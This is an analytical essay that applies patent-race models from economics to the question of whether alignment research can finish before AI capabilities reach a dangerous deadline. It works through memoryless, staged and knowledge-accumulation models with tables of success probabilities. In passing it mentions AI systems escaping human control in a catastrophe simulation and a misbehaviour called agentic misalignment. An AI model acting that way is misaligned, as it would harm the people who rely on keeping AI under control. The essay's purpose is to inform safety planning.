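# Patent-race models applied to alignment research and its deadline

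## The question and the economic models brought to it

A patent race is an economic model in which rivals spend money on research and the first to make a discovery takes all or most of the reward. Economists have used such models since the 1970s, and *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) presents one of the early ones. Because nobody can schedule a discovery, the models treat its date as random and assume that more research effort makes an early discovery more likely.

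The mathematics of patent races also fits alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, while capability research makes the systems more powerful. Suppose that capability research will at some date produce systems that nobody can use safely unless the alignment research is already done. That date is the deadline. The question is how much extra alignment research raises the chance of finishing before the deadline, and how much extra time does.

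People close to AI development disagree about how many extra years alignment research needs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that developers must slow capability research so that risk prevention can keep up (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his estimate that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is far too little. He writes for the AI Futures Project, which holds that getting the risk very low would require many years of slowdown, and that high confidence in aligning superintelligent AI is more than a year or two away even with AI helping on the research. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) had reported on a plan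 to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

This is partly a disagreement about how much work is left and partly one about how much a little more work would raise the chance of success. That effect can differ a lot between problems that take equally long on average.

### Two games with one die

A player who rolls a die once a month until it lands on six has a one-in-six chance of stopping in each month they are still playing. The chance that an event happens per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet, is called its hazard rate. In this example the hazard rate never changes, so someone who has rolled forty times without a six is no closer to one than a beginner. A process is memoryless if, like this one, its hazard rate does not depend on how long or how hard anyone has already tried.

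In a second game with the same die, the player adds up the rolls and stops when the total reaches 19. The 19 represents a work requirement, the total amount of research needed to solve the problem. This game takes 5.9 rolls on average and the first takes 6, but their hazard rates are quite different. Three rolls cannot total more than 18, so the hazard is zero for the first three months. It is about 10% in the fourth month, and a player still rolling in the fifth has about a one in three chance of stopping then.

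| Rolls before the deadline | Chance of a six by then | Chance of a total of 19 by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 0% |
| 4 | 52% | 10% |
| 5 | 60% | 40% |
| 6 | 67% | 72% |
| 10 | 84% | over 99.9% |

A fifth roll raises the chance of success by 8 percentage points for the player waiting for a six and by 30 for the player adding up rolls. With only three rolls, the player adding up gets more than halfway to the target total on average but has no chance of reaching it.

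The die stands for luck in research, but players can improve their odds by paying for more rolls per month or getting the deadline moved. The games are consistent with Amodei (2026), who objects in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to picturing AI itself as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do.

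### The general formula

Write T for the deadline and z(t) for the amount of research done between now and time t. Write F(z) for the probability that the problem needs an amount z or less. Then

**chance of success by time T = F(z(T)).**

Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, set up her model of competing firms in this form. She defined T as "the calendar date of Doomsday", but also allowed T to be read as the date when firms give up on the project.

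The formula separates uncertainty about how much work will be done by the deadline from uncertainty about how much work the problem requires. The work done, z(T), depends on people, money and time. If researchers complete μ(t) units of work per month, z(T) is the sum of μ(t) over all the months from now to the deadline. F describes the problem itself, and Reinganum allowed it to be read as either an objective fact or a belief that all players share. For alignment it can only be a belief, because nobody has a sample of solved alignment problems from which to count frequencies. Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, likewise put a subjective probability distribution over the difficulty of a task. Only work done from today on counts toward z. Past research affects F instead, because its results change what people should believe about the work remaining.

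A small amount of extra research, Δz, raises the chance of success by roughly F′(z(T)) × Δz. The slope F′ measures how likely the requirement is to lie just beyond the amount that can be done by the deadline, so extra research matters only when the work would otherwise have fallen slightly short. If the deadline is uncertain, the chance of success is the average of F(z(T)) over the possible dates.

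*How hard a problem is alignment*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, comes close to giving values for these quantities. It puts the work done since 2001 at between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years. Its guess is that the work is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding the laborious detail work. The field grows by roughly 20% a year. After five more years at that rate, the total work done would be about two and a half times as large, or 25% of what is needed, and 50% excluding the detail work. If the field grew by 50% a year, those figures would be about 40% and 80%.

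The person-year figures come from rough estimates that the writer asked chatbots to make, some of which did not overlap, and the writer calls the 10% a gut feeling. Being 25% done at the deadline is also not the same as having a 25% chance of success. If the requirement is known exactly, being 25% done means certain failure. If research is memoryless, "25% done" means nothing, because past work does not bring the discovery any nearer. Turning the estimate into a probability requires the spread around it, which is F.

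### What economists wanted from these models

Economists built patent-race models to explain how much firms spend on research, how many firms enter and which of them wins. Loury used his model to study competitive entry and then welfare, meaning whether the outcome is good for society. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked when a race produces vigorous competition and when it collapses into a monopoly. For alignment, the quantity of interest is the chance of discovery by a given date, which these economists used as an input, so much of the analysis they built on it can wait.

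Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, sorts the models into families by what past research is worth:

- **Memoryless models**, such as Loury's and Reinganum's. Effort today buys a chance of discovery today, and nothing carries over to tomorrow. Fudenberg and colleagues remark that such a contest is hardly a race, since no firm can ever pull ahead.
- **Multi-stage models.** A stage is one of several steps that a firm must complete in order before it makes the discovery. A firm can now lead by a stage or two, although in several of these models each single stage is again memoryless.
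- **Knowledge-accumulation models**, such as Doraszelski's own. Each firm has a knowledge stock, the accumulated result of past research that still helps later research. Its hazard rate has one part that depends on current effort and another that depends on the stock. The stock can also shrink, for instance when experienced staff leave. Setting the stock's contribution to zero gives back the memoryless case.

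Which family suits alignment is an empirical matter, and not one that the economists had any reason to settle.

### Two races

People who talk about an AI race often conflate two contests. In one, laboratories race each other to a capability. This resembles a patent race fairly closely, because each laboratory would rather be first and being first may bring customers, money or power. In the other, alignment research races a deadline set by the contest between laboratories.

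In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, carefully distinguishes the race between laboratories from the race to finish alignment research before its deadline. He starts from the claim that "safety progress takes time", which would be true even if there were only one laboratory. He then treats competition as a reason the time may be short. Both races matter in what he calls burning a lead, where a laboratory that is ahead slows down to work on safety and has only as much time as its lead provides.

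In the race against the deadline, alignment and capability research do not compete for a common prize. Capability research earns its rewards whether or not alignment research has finished, and alignment researchers gain nothing by discouraging a competitor, which is a large part of what firms do in the economic models. The same organisation may also do both kinds of research. Anthropic builds some of the most capable models and, Amodei writes, has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks. Unlike a firm in a patent race, which cannot set its rival's speed, a laboratory that employs both kinds of researcher can change z and T together, as far as its competitors let it, by moving people from one kind of research to the other or by holding back a model.

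So the mathematics of finishing by a date applies fairly directly to alignment research. The results about how rivals respond to each other's spending describe the contest between laboratories, and they matter for alignment mainly because that contest affects the deadline.

| Element of a patent race | Counterpart in alignment | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals: firms seeking the same discovery | Alignment research and capability research | Doubtful: they seek different things, and some work advances both |
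| Prize: a patent for the first to succeed | Safe use of powerful AI systems | Doubtful: the benefit is not reserved for whoever does the research |
| Discovery: one recognisable invention | Methods good enough for the systems that arrive at the deadline | Doubtful: there may be no single discovery and no agreed test for it |
| Effort: spending on research | Researchers, computing power and time | Good, provided the work bears on the systems that actually arrive |
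| End of the race: the first success | Alignment research finishes, or the deadline comes | Partly doubtful: capability research continues, and later systems may need more |

The row on discovery looks weakest. *How hard a problem is alignment* expects AI safety to resemble nuclear or air safety, where engineers add layers of precautions and patch holes until the result is safe enough. It allows that some abstract discovery may still be missing, but doubts that one such discovery would be enough. Its example of work that counts for both runners is making reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding some of its outputs) less prone to flattery and cheating, which it calls "capabilities-and-safety rolled into one".

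Researchers also disagree about how far away the finish line is, and whether the field has already crossed it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article itself takes the opposite view. Patent examiners decide whether an invention exists, but alignment has no equivalent, so two people can hold different versions of F because they disagree about the problem or because they mean different things by "solved".

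### The running example

To compare the models, suppose that alignment takes 10 years on average at present effort and that the deadline is 5 years away. Both numbers are invented. If we measure research in years of work at present effort, then z(5) = 5 and the average requirement under F is 10.

The average amount of work required does not determine the chance of success by the deadline. If the problem needs exactly 10 years of work, the chance is zero, and a sixth year would not change it. If the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20 years, the chance is 25%, and a sixth year raises it to 30%. If the problem is equally likely to need 2 years or 18, the chance is 50%, and a sixth year again adds nothing. Three people could therefore agree on the average and the deadline but disagree about whether the situation is hopeless and whether a one-year delay is worth pursuing.

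Whichever F is right, the formula shows how much extra effort has the same effect as a given amount of extra time. Moving the deadline from 5 years to 6 raises z(T) from 5 to 6. A 20% increase in effort over the original 5 years does the same, so both raise the chance of success equally. This assumes that 20% more effort produces 20% more research, which is optimistic if good researchers are hard to find or must wait for one another's results. It also assumes that the extra year is like the years before it.

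## Discovery that can come at any moment, set against a deadline

The running example fixes the average amount of work that alignment needs, but leaves open how the possibilities spread around that average. Reinganum needed the same missing piece for her firms, and chose the exponential distribution:

**F(z) = 1 − exp(−λz)**

Here 1/λ is the average amount of knowledge that a discovery requires. A firm in her model chooses how fast to gather knowledge, μ(t), and only the moment of discovery is random. A firm that has not yet succeeded has a chance of λμ(t)dt of doing so in the next short interval dt. The knowledge it has already gathered does not affect that chance, so this is the game of waiting for a six, with the monthly roll replaced by ever more frequent rolls that each have a smaller chance of success.

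Reinganum chose the exponential partly because it was convenient and earlier models had used it. She also wrote that if F is a belief, the exponential is an extremely "diffuse" prior, a starting belief that commits its holder to very little. However much knowledge has failed to produce the discovery, the next bit is as likely to produce it as any earlier bit was.

If the work alignment requires is exponentially distributed with an average of 10 years, there is a 9.5% chance that it needs less than one year, an even chance that it needs less than 6.9 years, and a 13.5% chance that it needs more than 20. Small requirements are the most likely. Anyone who is sure that alignment needs at least several more years of work holds a different belief. So does anyone who is unsure of the success rate λ, because they would take a long run of failures as evidence that the problem is hard.

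### A deadline with a known date

Write a for the alignment hazard, the yearly hazard rate of solving alignment. At constant effort a = λμ. In the running example a is 0.1 per year, or about 1 in 120 per month. Five years contain 60 months, and the chance of failing in all of them is (119/120)^60, or 60.5%. Cutting the months into days and then into instants moves this to exp(−0.5), or 60.7%. In general,

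**chance of success by a fixed deadline T = 1 − exp(−aT)**

which comes to 39% for the running example. The belief that any requirement from 0 to 20 years is equally likely has the same average and gave only 25%. The exponential does better because it puts more weight on the problem being nearly solved already. It also has a long tail of very slow discoveries, which pull the average up, and so a deadline exactly equal to the average time needed leaves a 63% chance of success rather than an even one.

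### A deadline that could come at any time

Nobody knows when AI systems that need alignment will arrive. The simplest way to model this uncertainty is to make the deadline memoryless too, with a hazard of m per year. An average wait of 5 years means m = 0.2.

Now two events are waiting to happen. In any short interval, alignment arrives with probability a·dt and the deadline with probability m·dt. When one of them finally does occur, the chance that it was alignment is a's share of the total. Neither hazard changes over time, so this share is the same whether the first event comes tomorrow or in thirty years:

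**chance that alignment comes before a random deadline = a/(a + m)**

In the running example that is 0.1/0.3, or 33%. Averaging 1 − exp(−aT) over all the possible dates T gives the same answer.

The average deadline is still 5 years away, yet the chance of success has dropped by 6 percentage points. Uncertainty about the date lowers the chance because early years of research are worth more than late ones, which are unnecessary if the discovery has already been made. Losing four years therefore lowers the chance by more than gaining four years raises it. If the deadline is equally likely to come after 1 year or after 9, the chances of success are 9.5% and 59%, which average 34%.

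### What one more month is worth

An extra month helps only if research would otherwise have missed the deadline and the discovery comes during that month. With a fixed deadline in the running example, the chance of missing is 61% and the chance of a discovery in any given month is 0.83%. Multiplying them shows that the extra month raises the chance of meeting the deadline by about 0.51 percentage points. In symbols, the gain is a·exp(−aT) per year of delay, or one-twelfth of that per month.

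With a random deadline, suppose that a pause moves the deadline back by one month, whatever its date would have been. The chance of missing the deadline is m/(a + m), or 67%, so the pause raises the chance of success by am/(a + m) per year of delay, or about 0.56 percentage points for one month. This gain is slightly larger than before because the chance of failure is slightly higher. In both cases the gain from a month's delay is a/12 times the chance of failure, so it can never exceed 0.83 points in this example.

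A slowdown that lengthens every possible wait for the deadline by the same proportion helps less than a pause that adds a month to each. If m falls so that the average wait grows from 60 months to 61, the chance of success rises by only 0.37 percentage points. Research is most likely to miss early deadlines, but the slowdown delays those the least, moving one that would have come in three months by only a day or two.

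These numbers bear on the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland. One extra year raises the chance of success from 39% to 45%, and two raise it to 50%. Reaching 90% would require 18 extra years. Two years remove less than a fifth of the risk, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's hope that a year or two could reduce it greatly. For two extra years to halve the chance of failure, either the hazard would have to be about 35% a year, which means solving alignment in under three years on average, or the extra years would have to be more productive than the present ones. The 10-year average is invented, but within the memoryless model anyone who expects a short delay to help a great deal must also think that alignment is fairly close.

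### When faster research helps most

Unlike extra time, extra effort applies to every year before the deadline. A small proportional increase in effort raises the chance of discovery by that proportion multiplied by aT·exp(−aT). With a 5-year deadline, 1% more effort adds 0.30 percentage points. The table keeps the average time required at 10 years and varies the deadline.

| Years to the deadline | Chance of success | Gain from one more month | Gain from 1% more effort |
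|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.75 points | 0.09 points |
| 5 | 39% | 0.51 points | 0.30 points |
| 10 | 63% | 0.31 points | 0.37 points |
| 20 | 86% | 0.11 points | 0.27 points |
| 40 | 98% | 0.02 points | 0.07 points |

An extra month is worth less the further away the deadline is. The value of extra effort rises and then falls as the deadline recedes, peaking at aT = 1, where the time until the deadline equals the average time needed. If the deadline is very near, a faster pace has little time to help, and if it is very far away, the research would probably have succeeded anyway. A random deadline puts the peak in the same place. The gain from a proportional increase in effort is then that proportion multiplied by am/(a + m)², which is greatest when a = m and the two average waits are equal.

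The same expression appears in a theory of prizes. In *Tournaments with a Standard*, Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024) studied contests in which contestants must meet a minimum standard to win a prize. They found that contestants work hardest when the standard is set at a mode of performance, a level where results cluster. A little more effort changes the outcome only for a contestant who would have landed right at the standard, so the organiser should set it where many contestants land.

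In a patent race, the standard becomes a deadline, after which a discovery earns nothing. Until a firm makes the discovery, its chance of doing so per unit of time (the hazard) equals its effort e, however long it has already worked. On a proportional time scale, where going from 5 years to 10 counts the same as going from 10 to 20, discovery times are most concentrated around their average, 1/e. A deadline at 1/e therefore draws out the most effort.

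This average is for a single firm, while the a in the alignment formula covers everyone working on the problem. Suppose five equal teams work independently and each would need 50 years on average. Their hazards add up, so the first success comes after 10 years on average. Each team works hardest when the deadline is 50 years away, but by then the chance that at least one has succeeded is over 99%. A little more effort from all of them raises the chance of success most when the deadline is only 10 years away.

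The two results also concern different questions. An organiser who wants effort may be content if nobody wins. Drugov and colleagues mention the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a 142-mile race for driverless cars in which the best vehicle covered 7.32 miles. DARPA, the American defence research agency, wanted to speed up work on autonomous vehicles, and the race could do that without a winner. For alignment researchers, effort doesn't make up for missing the deadline, and a later date is always better if effort stays the same.

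Effort might fall after a delay, since people often relax when they get an extension. When Reinganum moved Doomsday further off in her model, each firm planned to work more slowly at every date, spreading its effort over the longer period, but planned to gather more knowledge in total by the end. Her firms also speed up as Doomsday approaches, because the chance to succeed later if they fail today is worth less as the remaining days run out. The result shows that a delay can be useful despite some slackening, but it does not prove that an alignment field would behave this way, since her firms are identical and work only for profit.

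### Early work is not wasted

Although discovery is memoryless, research done years before the deadline still raises the chance of success, which depends on the total work done by T. If researchers in the running example took the first of the five years off, their chance would fall from 39% to 33%. Taking the last year off would have the same effect.

As with the die, though, failed effort doesn't improve the odds of later attempts. Four years of work give a 33% chance of success, but if they produce no solution, the chance of finding one in the fifth year is 9.5%, the same as if no one had worked on the problem before then.

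In the solution to Reinganum's model, each firm's effort depends on the date and not on anyone's accumulated knowledge, so a firm with records of many failed experiments works exactly as hard as one with none. She warned that this result would not carry over to other distributions.

Her model even contains a reason to start early. The yearly cost of research rises with the square of its speed, so doing five years' work in one year costs five times as much as spreading it evenly over five. Alignment research may well have similar costs, since a field that suddenly grows fivefold will hire less carefully and have fewer experienced people to supervise each newcomer.

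The hazard in a memoryless model can also change over time, provided it depends only on current effort. If effort grows by 20% a year, the rate that *How hard a problem is alignment* gives for the field, and the extra people are as useful as the present ones, five years contain 8.2 years of work at today's effort. The chance of success is then 56% instead of 39%. Adding a month at the end raises that chance by 0.92 percentage points instead of 0.51, because the field is by then about two and a half times as large.

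### Attempts to simulate the race

A few people have tried to model this race with estimated dates. *Safety timelines*, a post from the research group Apart Research, starts from a meeting in London where fourteen people drew their forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on a whiteboard. Very few of them had considered when alignment would be solved, and those who gave a date chose 2037, then fifteen years away, or earlier. The post represents the date as a bell curve centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of 10 years, and compares random draws from it with forecasts for a weak form of AGI on the prediction site Metaculus. Alignment came first in 58.73% of the draws.

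The two decimal places suggest more precision than the model supports. The post describes the bell curve as purely illustrative, and the curve implies a chance of about 7% that somebody had solved alignment before the meeting. One commenter proposed a better approach, which was to look up how long past research programmes resembling alignment took, for instance by searching old government grants.

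A more elaborate simulation grew out of a survey of people interested in AI risk. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, by Bates, reports a search for models of AI catastrophe with explicit steps and probabilities. Bates found only one, by Carlsmith, along with ten reviews that put other numbers into it. Carlsmith's model multiplies the probabilities of a chain of six steps to get the risk of catastrophe. It does not include the order in which alignment and catastrophe would arrive. Bates then asked 42 people for their own estimates, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, and planned a second essay on the structure of such models.

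The second essay was entered in a competition run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which offered $225,000 for ideas that could influence its views on AI (EA Forum, *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, 2023). It kept Carlsmith's steps but gave each a duration and added two competitors. An AI that escaped human control now had to cause a catastrophe before researchers solved alignment and before some other disaster, such as a nuclear war, struck. The simulation ran this race thousands of times. It drew dates at random from the survey answers and held the steps' probabilities at their averages, so that any change in the result would come from the timing.

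The estimated risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. (The text at one point calls this an increase of about 30%, which must be a slip for a decrease.) The overall risk of disaster fell by less, because part of the probability moved to the other disasters.

About 20% of respondents expected alignment strictly before catastrophe, and a few more expected the two at almost the same time. The medians alone would hide this, because the median respondent expected catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and alignment in 2060. When the dates vary by decades, a gap of a few years between the medians does little to determine which comes first. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment trails catastrophe by 5 years on average and that both dates are normally distributed. Alignment would come first in about one in 5,000 cases if each date had a standard deviation of 1 year, but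 in 41% of cases if each had a standard deviation of 15 years. Similarly, research in the running example has a 39% chance of meeting the 5-year deadline, even though the median time to solve alignment is 6.9 years.

Some of the spread in the survey reflects disagreement between respondents rather than any one respondent's uncertainty. If the simulation drew the two dates separately, it paired one respondent's alignment date with another's catastrophe date, creating races that nobody had forecast. A respondent who expects both dates to be late may be just as pessimistic about whether alignment will come first as one who expects both soon.

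Delay reduced the risk much less in the simulation than in the running example. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, or cut it by about 0.1 percentage points per year, though the author did not trust the model to that level of detail. In the memoryless model, a halving over some 50 years would correspond to an average alignment time of about 70 years. The effect was weak partly because some respondents gave no date for alignment. The simulation treated their answers as a belief that alignment is impossible, so delay could not help in those races.

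The author, a health economist by background who disclaims expertise in AI, was open about the model's weaknesses compared with Carlsmith's:

- Time may not be what holds alignment back. If the real constraint is money or expertise, a model driven by dates can give a confident wrong answer, where Carlsmith's simply leaves the matter out.
- Governments may raise or cut funding for alignment as the risk becomes clearer. Neither model handles this well.
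- The new model is a good deal more complicated. Textbooks advise against forcing timing into a chain of this kind, and the author ended up agreeing with them.
- Solving alignment may take several steps instead of happening all at once.

The survey also had a problem, since respondents understood "Alignment" in different ways. In the simulation, it meant a solution so complete that the risk from out-of-control AI drops to zero, a definition the author later thought too strict. In a side experiment, researchers could also win by inventing a reliable test for whether a system is aligned, provided they had it before anyone exposed an AI to situations where it could do great harm. This turned a significant part of the remaining risk into success, and the author guessed that a plausible multi-step account of alignment could halve the estimate again.

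## Progress that accumulates towards a required amount of work

In the memoryless model, a field that has searched for four years without success is no nearer to a solution than one that starts today. At the other extreme, each month of research at present effort reduces the remaining work by a month, and the total is known in advance. If alignment needs exactly 10 years of work at present effort and the deadline is 5 years away, research will miss it. Research would still miss it if effort rose by 90%, because five years would then contain only 9.5 years of work. Doubling effort would make success certain, and so would raising it by 25% and delaying the deadline by three years.

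With a known work requirement and a fixed deadline, F jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. An extra month therefore changes the outcome only for a field that would otherwise finish less than a month late. A field on course to finish just in time will miss the deadline if it loses a month of work, whether in the first year or at the end.

Nobody knows exactly how much work alignment requires. But people can doubt any particular figure and still think research builds on earlier research, so the useful cases lie between the two extremes.

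### Research in stages

Suppose that the field must complete n stages in order, and that each stage is a memoryless search. Fudenberg and colleagues gave their firms two stages: "the conceptual definition of a research program", followed by work towards a design that a firm can patent. A year of failure within a stage leaves the field no further on, but it keeps the stages it has finished. For the average to stay at 10 years, each stage must take 10/n years on average, or 2.5 years if there are four. Then

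**chance of success by T = 1 − exp(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + xⁿ⁻¹/(n−1)!), where x = nT/10**

With n = 1, this is the memoryless formula. As n grows, fast and slow stages tend to cancel out, so the finishing time tends to fall closer to 10 years.

| Research process | Chance by 5 years | Gain from one more month | Chance by 10 years | Gain from one more month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stage (memoryless) | 39% | 0.51 points | 63% | 0.31 points |
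| 4 stages | 14% | 0.60 points | 57% | 0.65 points |
| 10 stages | 3% | 0.30 points | 54% | 1.04 points |
| Fixed requirement | 0% | none | 100%, with no time to spare | none |

The gain from an extra month is the chance that the field would finish in that month. With one stage, the possible finishing dates are spread over decades and the early ones are the most likely, so an extra month is worth less the later it comes. With ten stages, the dates cluster around 10 years, with a standard deviation of about 3 years. A 5-year deadline comes before most of them, while a 10-year deadline falls near the middle, where an extra month gains more than three times as much as in the one-stage, memoryless model. Four stages give the largest gain at 5 years because the dates are spread widely enough to make finishing around then reasonably likely, but not so widely that the chance of finishing in any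 given month is small.

If research must pass through several stages, success within 5 years is therefore less likely, but a long pause is more effective. Reaching a 90% chance of success takes 18 extra years in the memoryless one-stage model, about 12 with four stages and about 9 with ten. Two extra years raise the chance from 14% to 31% with four stages, and from 39% to 50% with one stage. Someone who accepts the four-stage model can agree with Amodei that a year or two would help a lot and with Lifland that it would be nowhere near enough.

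Partial progress also becomes evidence about whether the field will finish before the deadline. With 5 years left, its chance of doing so is 14% with four stages to go, 32% with three, 59% with two and 86% with one. In a memoryless model, there is no partial progress to observe before success.

Kim and Taylor (2025), in *Execution vs. Training under Endogenous Deadlines*, compared one slow breakthrough with two successive ones that are each twice as fast. Both routes take the same time on average, but the single breakthrough is more likely to meet a short deadline and the pair is more likely to meet a long one. If the average is 10 years, both routes have a 72% chance of meeting a deadline of 12.6 years.

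They asked how a manager should choose between such routes. Their example is the race for a COVID-19 vaccine, in which some developers used established methods while Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna first had to master a new technology. If completing the first step brings no extra time, a manager with a distant deadline should start on the two-step route and switch to the direct one if the first step is still incomplete when time runs short. Ignoring running costs, which the manager also weighs, the time to switch is when the direct route has an even chance of succeeding before the deadline. In the running example that is 6.9 years before the deadline, so a field with only 5 years should take the direct route from the start.

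For alignment, the direct route might mean extending today's training methods, and the two-step route might mean first building a theory of how AI systems acquire goals. Which route is better also depends on whether the first breakthrough moves the deadline. An extension of 2.2 years, given only if the field makes that breakthrough in time, would make the two routes equally good even with 5 years to go. A laboratory might extend the deadline if an early result convinced it that the rest of the work was worth waiting for, but it might also take the result as a reason to worry less and go faster.

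Stages only move forward, whereas real projects have setbacks. Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka (2026), in *Optimal Project Management*, model progress as a steady drift, produced by effort, plus random noise. The project ends when progress reaches a target. They interpret the distance to the target as the effort that people currently expect to need, so an intermediate task that proves unexpectedly hard increases the distance. If the noise is set so that the finishing time has the same spread as with four stages, the chance of success is 11% by 5 years and 59% by 10. With four stages, the chances are 14% and 57%, so dividing the work into discrete stages seems to make little difference.

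In the model of Bonatti and colleagues, a manager who can observe effort asks for more of it as the target gets nearer, and abandons the project to collect a salvage value if progress falls too far behind. Abandoning alignment research has no comparable payoff unless developers also give up building the systems that need it.

### When the deadline is uncertain

If the deadline is also memoryless, with an average wait of 5 years, its hazard is 0.2 per year. In a four-stage field, the current stage has a hazard of 0.4 per year, so it finishes before the deadline with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If it does, the average remaining wait for the deadline is still 5 years, so the next stage has the same chance. The probability that all four stages finish before the deadline is therefore (2/3)⁴, or 20%. It is 33% with one stage and 16% with ten. With a fixed requirement it is 14%, the probability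 that the deadline does not arrive within 10 years.

The gap between the best and worst cases is 39 points with a fixed 5-year deadline and 20 with a random one. The main advantage of a field that accumulates progress is that it will almost certainly finish if it has 20 years. A fixed 5-year deadline never gives it that long, but a random deadline sometimes does. A random deadline also sometimes arrives after only a year or two, which hurts the memoryless field most, since the others had little chance of finishing by then or even by year 5.

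The threshold becomes smoother for the same reason. If the known requirement were 9 years instead of 10, the chance of meeting a fixed 5-year deadline would still be zero, but the chance of meeting the random one would rise from 14% to 17%. Work done now can therefore matter even if the field will probably fall short, because the deadline could come late enough that any one month of work decides whether the field meets it.

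A one-month pause raises each of the four chances by about 1.7% of its value, because there is one month less in which the deadline could arrive before the work is done. The increase is 0.56 percentage points with one stage, 0.33 with four, 0.27 with ten and 0.23 with a fixed requirement. The pause therefore adds most where the chance was already highest, whereas with a fixed 5-year deadline it added most in the four-stage case.

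All this assumes that the deadline might come very late. Someone who is sure that the deadline is 3 to 7 years away and that alignment needs 10 years of work should still put the chance of finishing in time at zero.

### Knowledge that lasts and knowledge that goes stale

The staged model keeps everything from a finished stage and nothing from an unfinished one. Doraszelski let knowledge build up continuously instead. With μ for current effort, as before, and z for the knowledge stock, his hazard rate and the yearly change in the stock are

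**hazard = λμ + γz^ψ**

**change in z = μ − δz**

Here λ measures how effective current work is, and γ measures how effective past work is. If λ is zero, only accumulated knowledge counts. Fudenberg and colleagues made this assumption in their first model, where current spending is useful only because it adds to a firm's experience.

If λ is zero, ψ is one, nothing decays, the stock starts at zero and γ is chosen so that the average time to success is again 10 years, the hazard rises steadily from zero. The chance of success is 18% by 5 years and 54% by 10, so the model behaves much like one with a few stages. Early work is now more valuable than late work, whereas in the memoryless model they were equally valuable. If researchers take the first of the five years off, their chance falls from 18% to 12%, but if they take the last year off it falls only to 17%, because the stock they have already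 built still gives them a chance of success that year.

Knowledge has diminishing returns when the exponent ψ is below one and increasing returns when ψ is above one, meaning that each addition to the stock helps more than the one before. Increasing returns would suit alignment if tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, tests for deception and new training methods were each of limited use until researchers had all of them.

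The last parameter, δ, is the share of the stock that disappears each year. In alignment, the stock can shrink when experienced staff leave or when AI systems change and old results stop applying. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that simple interventions have been very effective on current models. For example, some extra training data and prompts reduced a misbehaviour he calls agentic misalignment to essentially zero. But these methods depend on researchers being able to read and understand what a model does, and he expects many of them not to work the same way once models are too capable for that. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that with very superhuman models "lots of stuff starts breaking down".

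In the example above, if a fifth of the stock decays each year, the chance of success by year 5 falls from 18% to 13%, and the chance by year 10 falls from 54% to 36%. Steady decay probably understates the problem, because a new architecture could make a large part of the stock useless all at once. If the old methods fail on the same systems that need alignment, the loss comes at the deadline, when no time remains to rebuild.

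Doraszelski offers a second interpretation in which nothing decays. Let z be the number of experiments still in progress, and let δ be the rate at which they finish. A share γ/δ of the finished experiments succeed. Under this interpretation, effort affects the hazard only after a delay, as it would in alignment if the important studies had to follow a model through long training or use. If experiments take two years on average, only 39% of those that start a year before the deadline will finish in time, so most of a late increase in funding would be wasted.

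### Parallel teams

In the memoryless model, two equal teams do as well as one team working twice as fast, even if they never communicate, since neither has partial results to share. If research has stages, the two teams match the single faster team only if each shares every completed stage immediately.

Suppose a second team, as productive as the entire present field, starts on the same problem with 5 years to go.

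| Research process | One team | Two teams that share nothing | Two teams that share each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stage | 39% | 63% | 63% |
| 4 stages | 14% | 27% | 57% |
| 10 stages | 3% | 6% | 54% |

With four stages, each team working alone has an 86% chance of failing, so both fail 73% of the time. If they share results, both move on as soon as either completes a stage. They then complete stages twice as fast, so 5 years of shared work are as good as 10 years of one team working alone. With ten stages, secrecy removes almost all the benefit of the second team, because one team would have to be lucky on many stages without being able to use the other's lucky results.

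The table assumes the teams' luck is independent. If both teams try the same idea in the same way, the second team adds much less, even in the memoryless case.

In *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2016) studied researchers who work separately on connected parts of a large project and choose when to reveal what they have solved. They found that immediate sharing is necessary for a high rate of progress, and in many cases sufficient. They also cite evidence that existing research rewards discourage immediate sharing. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) explains that a team publishing a partial result secures credit for it but gives up its lead on the larger goal.

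Which motive is stronger depends on the details. The same paper describes a model by Boyer in which researchers sometimes publish early because they fear losing the larger race, and one by Heesen in which sharing everything is the only equilibrium under certain symmetry assumptions. It adds that sharing rules affect who takes part at each stage, so more sharing does not necessarily mean faster progress. AI laboratories have a further reason for secrecy when an alignment method also improves their products.

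Some work may be impossible to divide. Several alignment researchers argue that the field will run out of calendar time before it runs out of people. In one toy example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Large groups can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available. If powerful AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years makes success impossible, even if the field gets all 900 person-years of divisible work in return.

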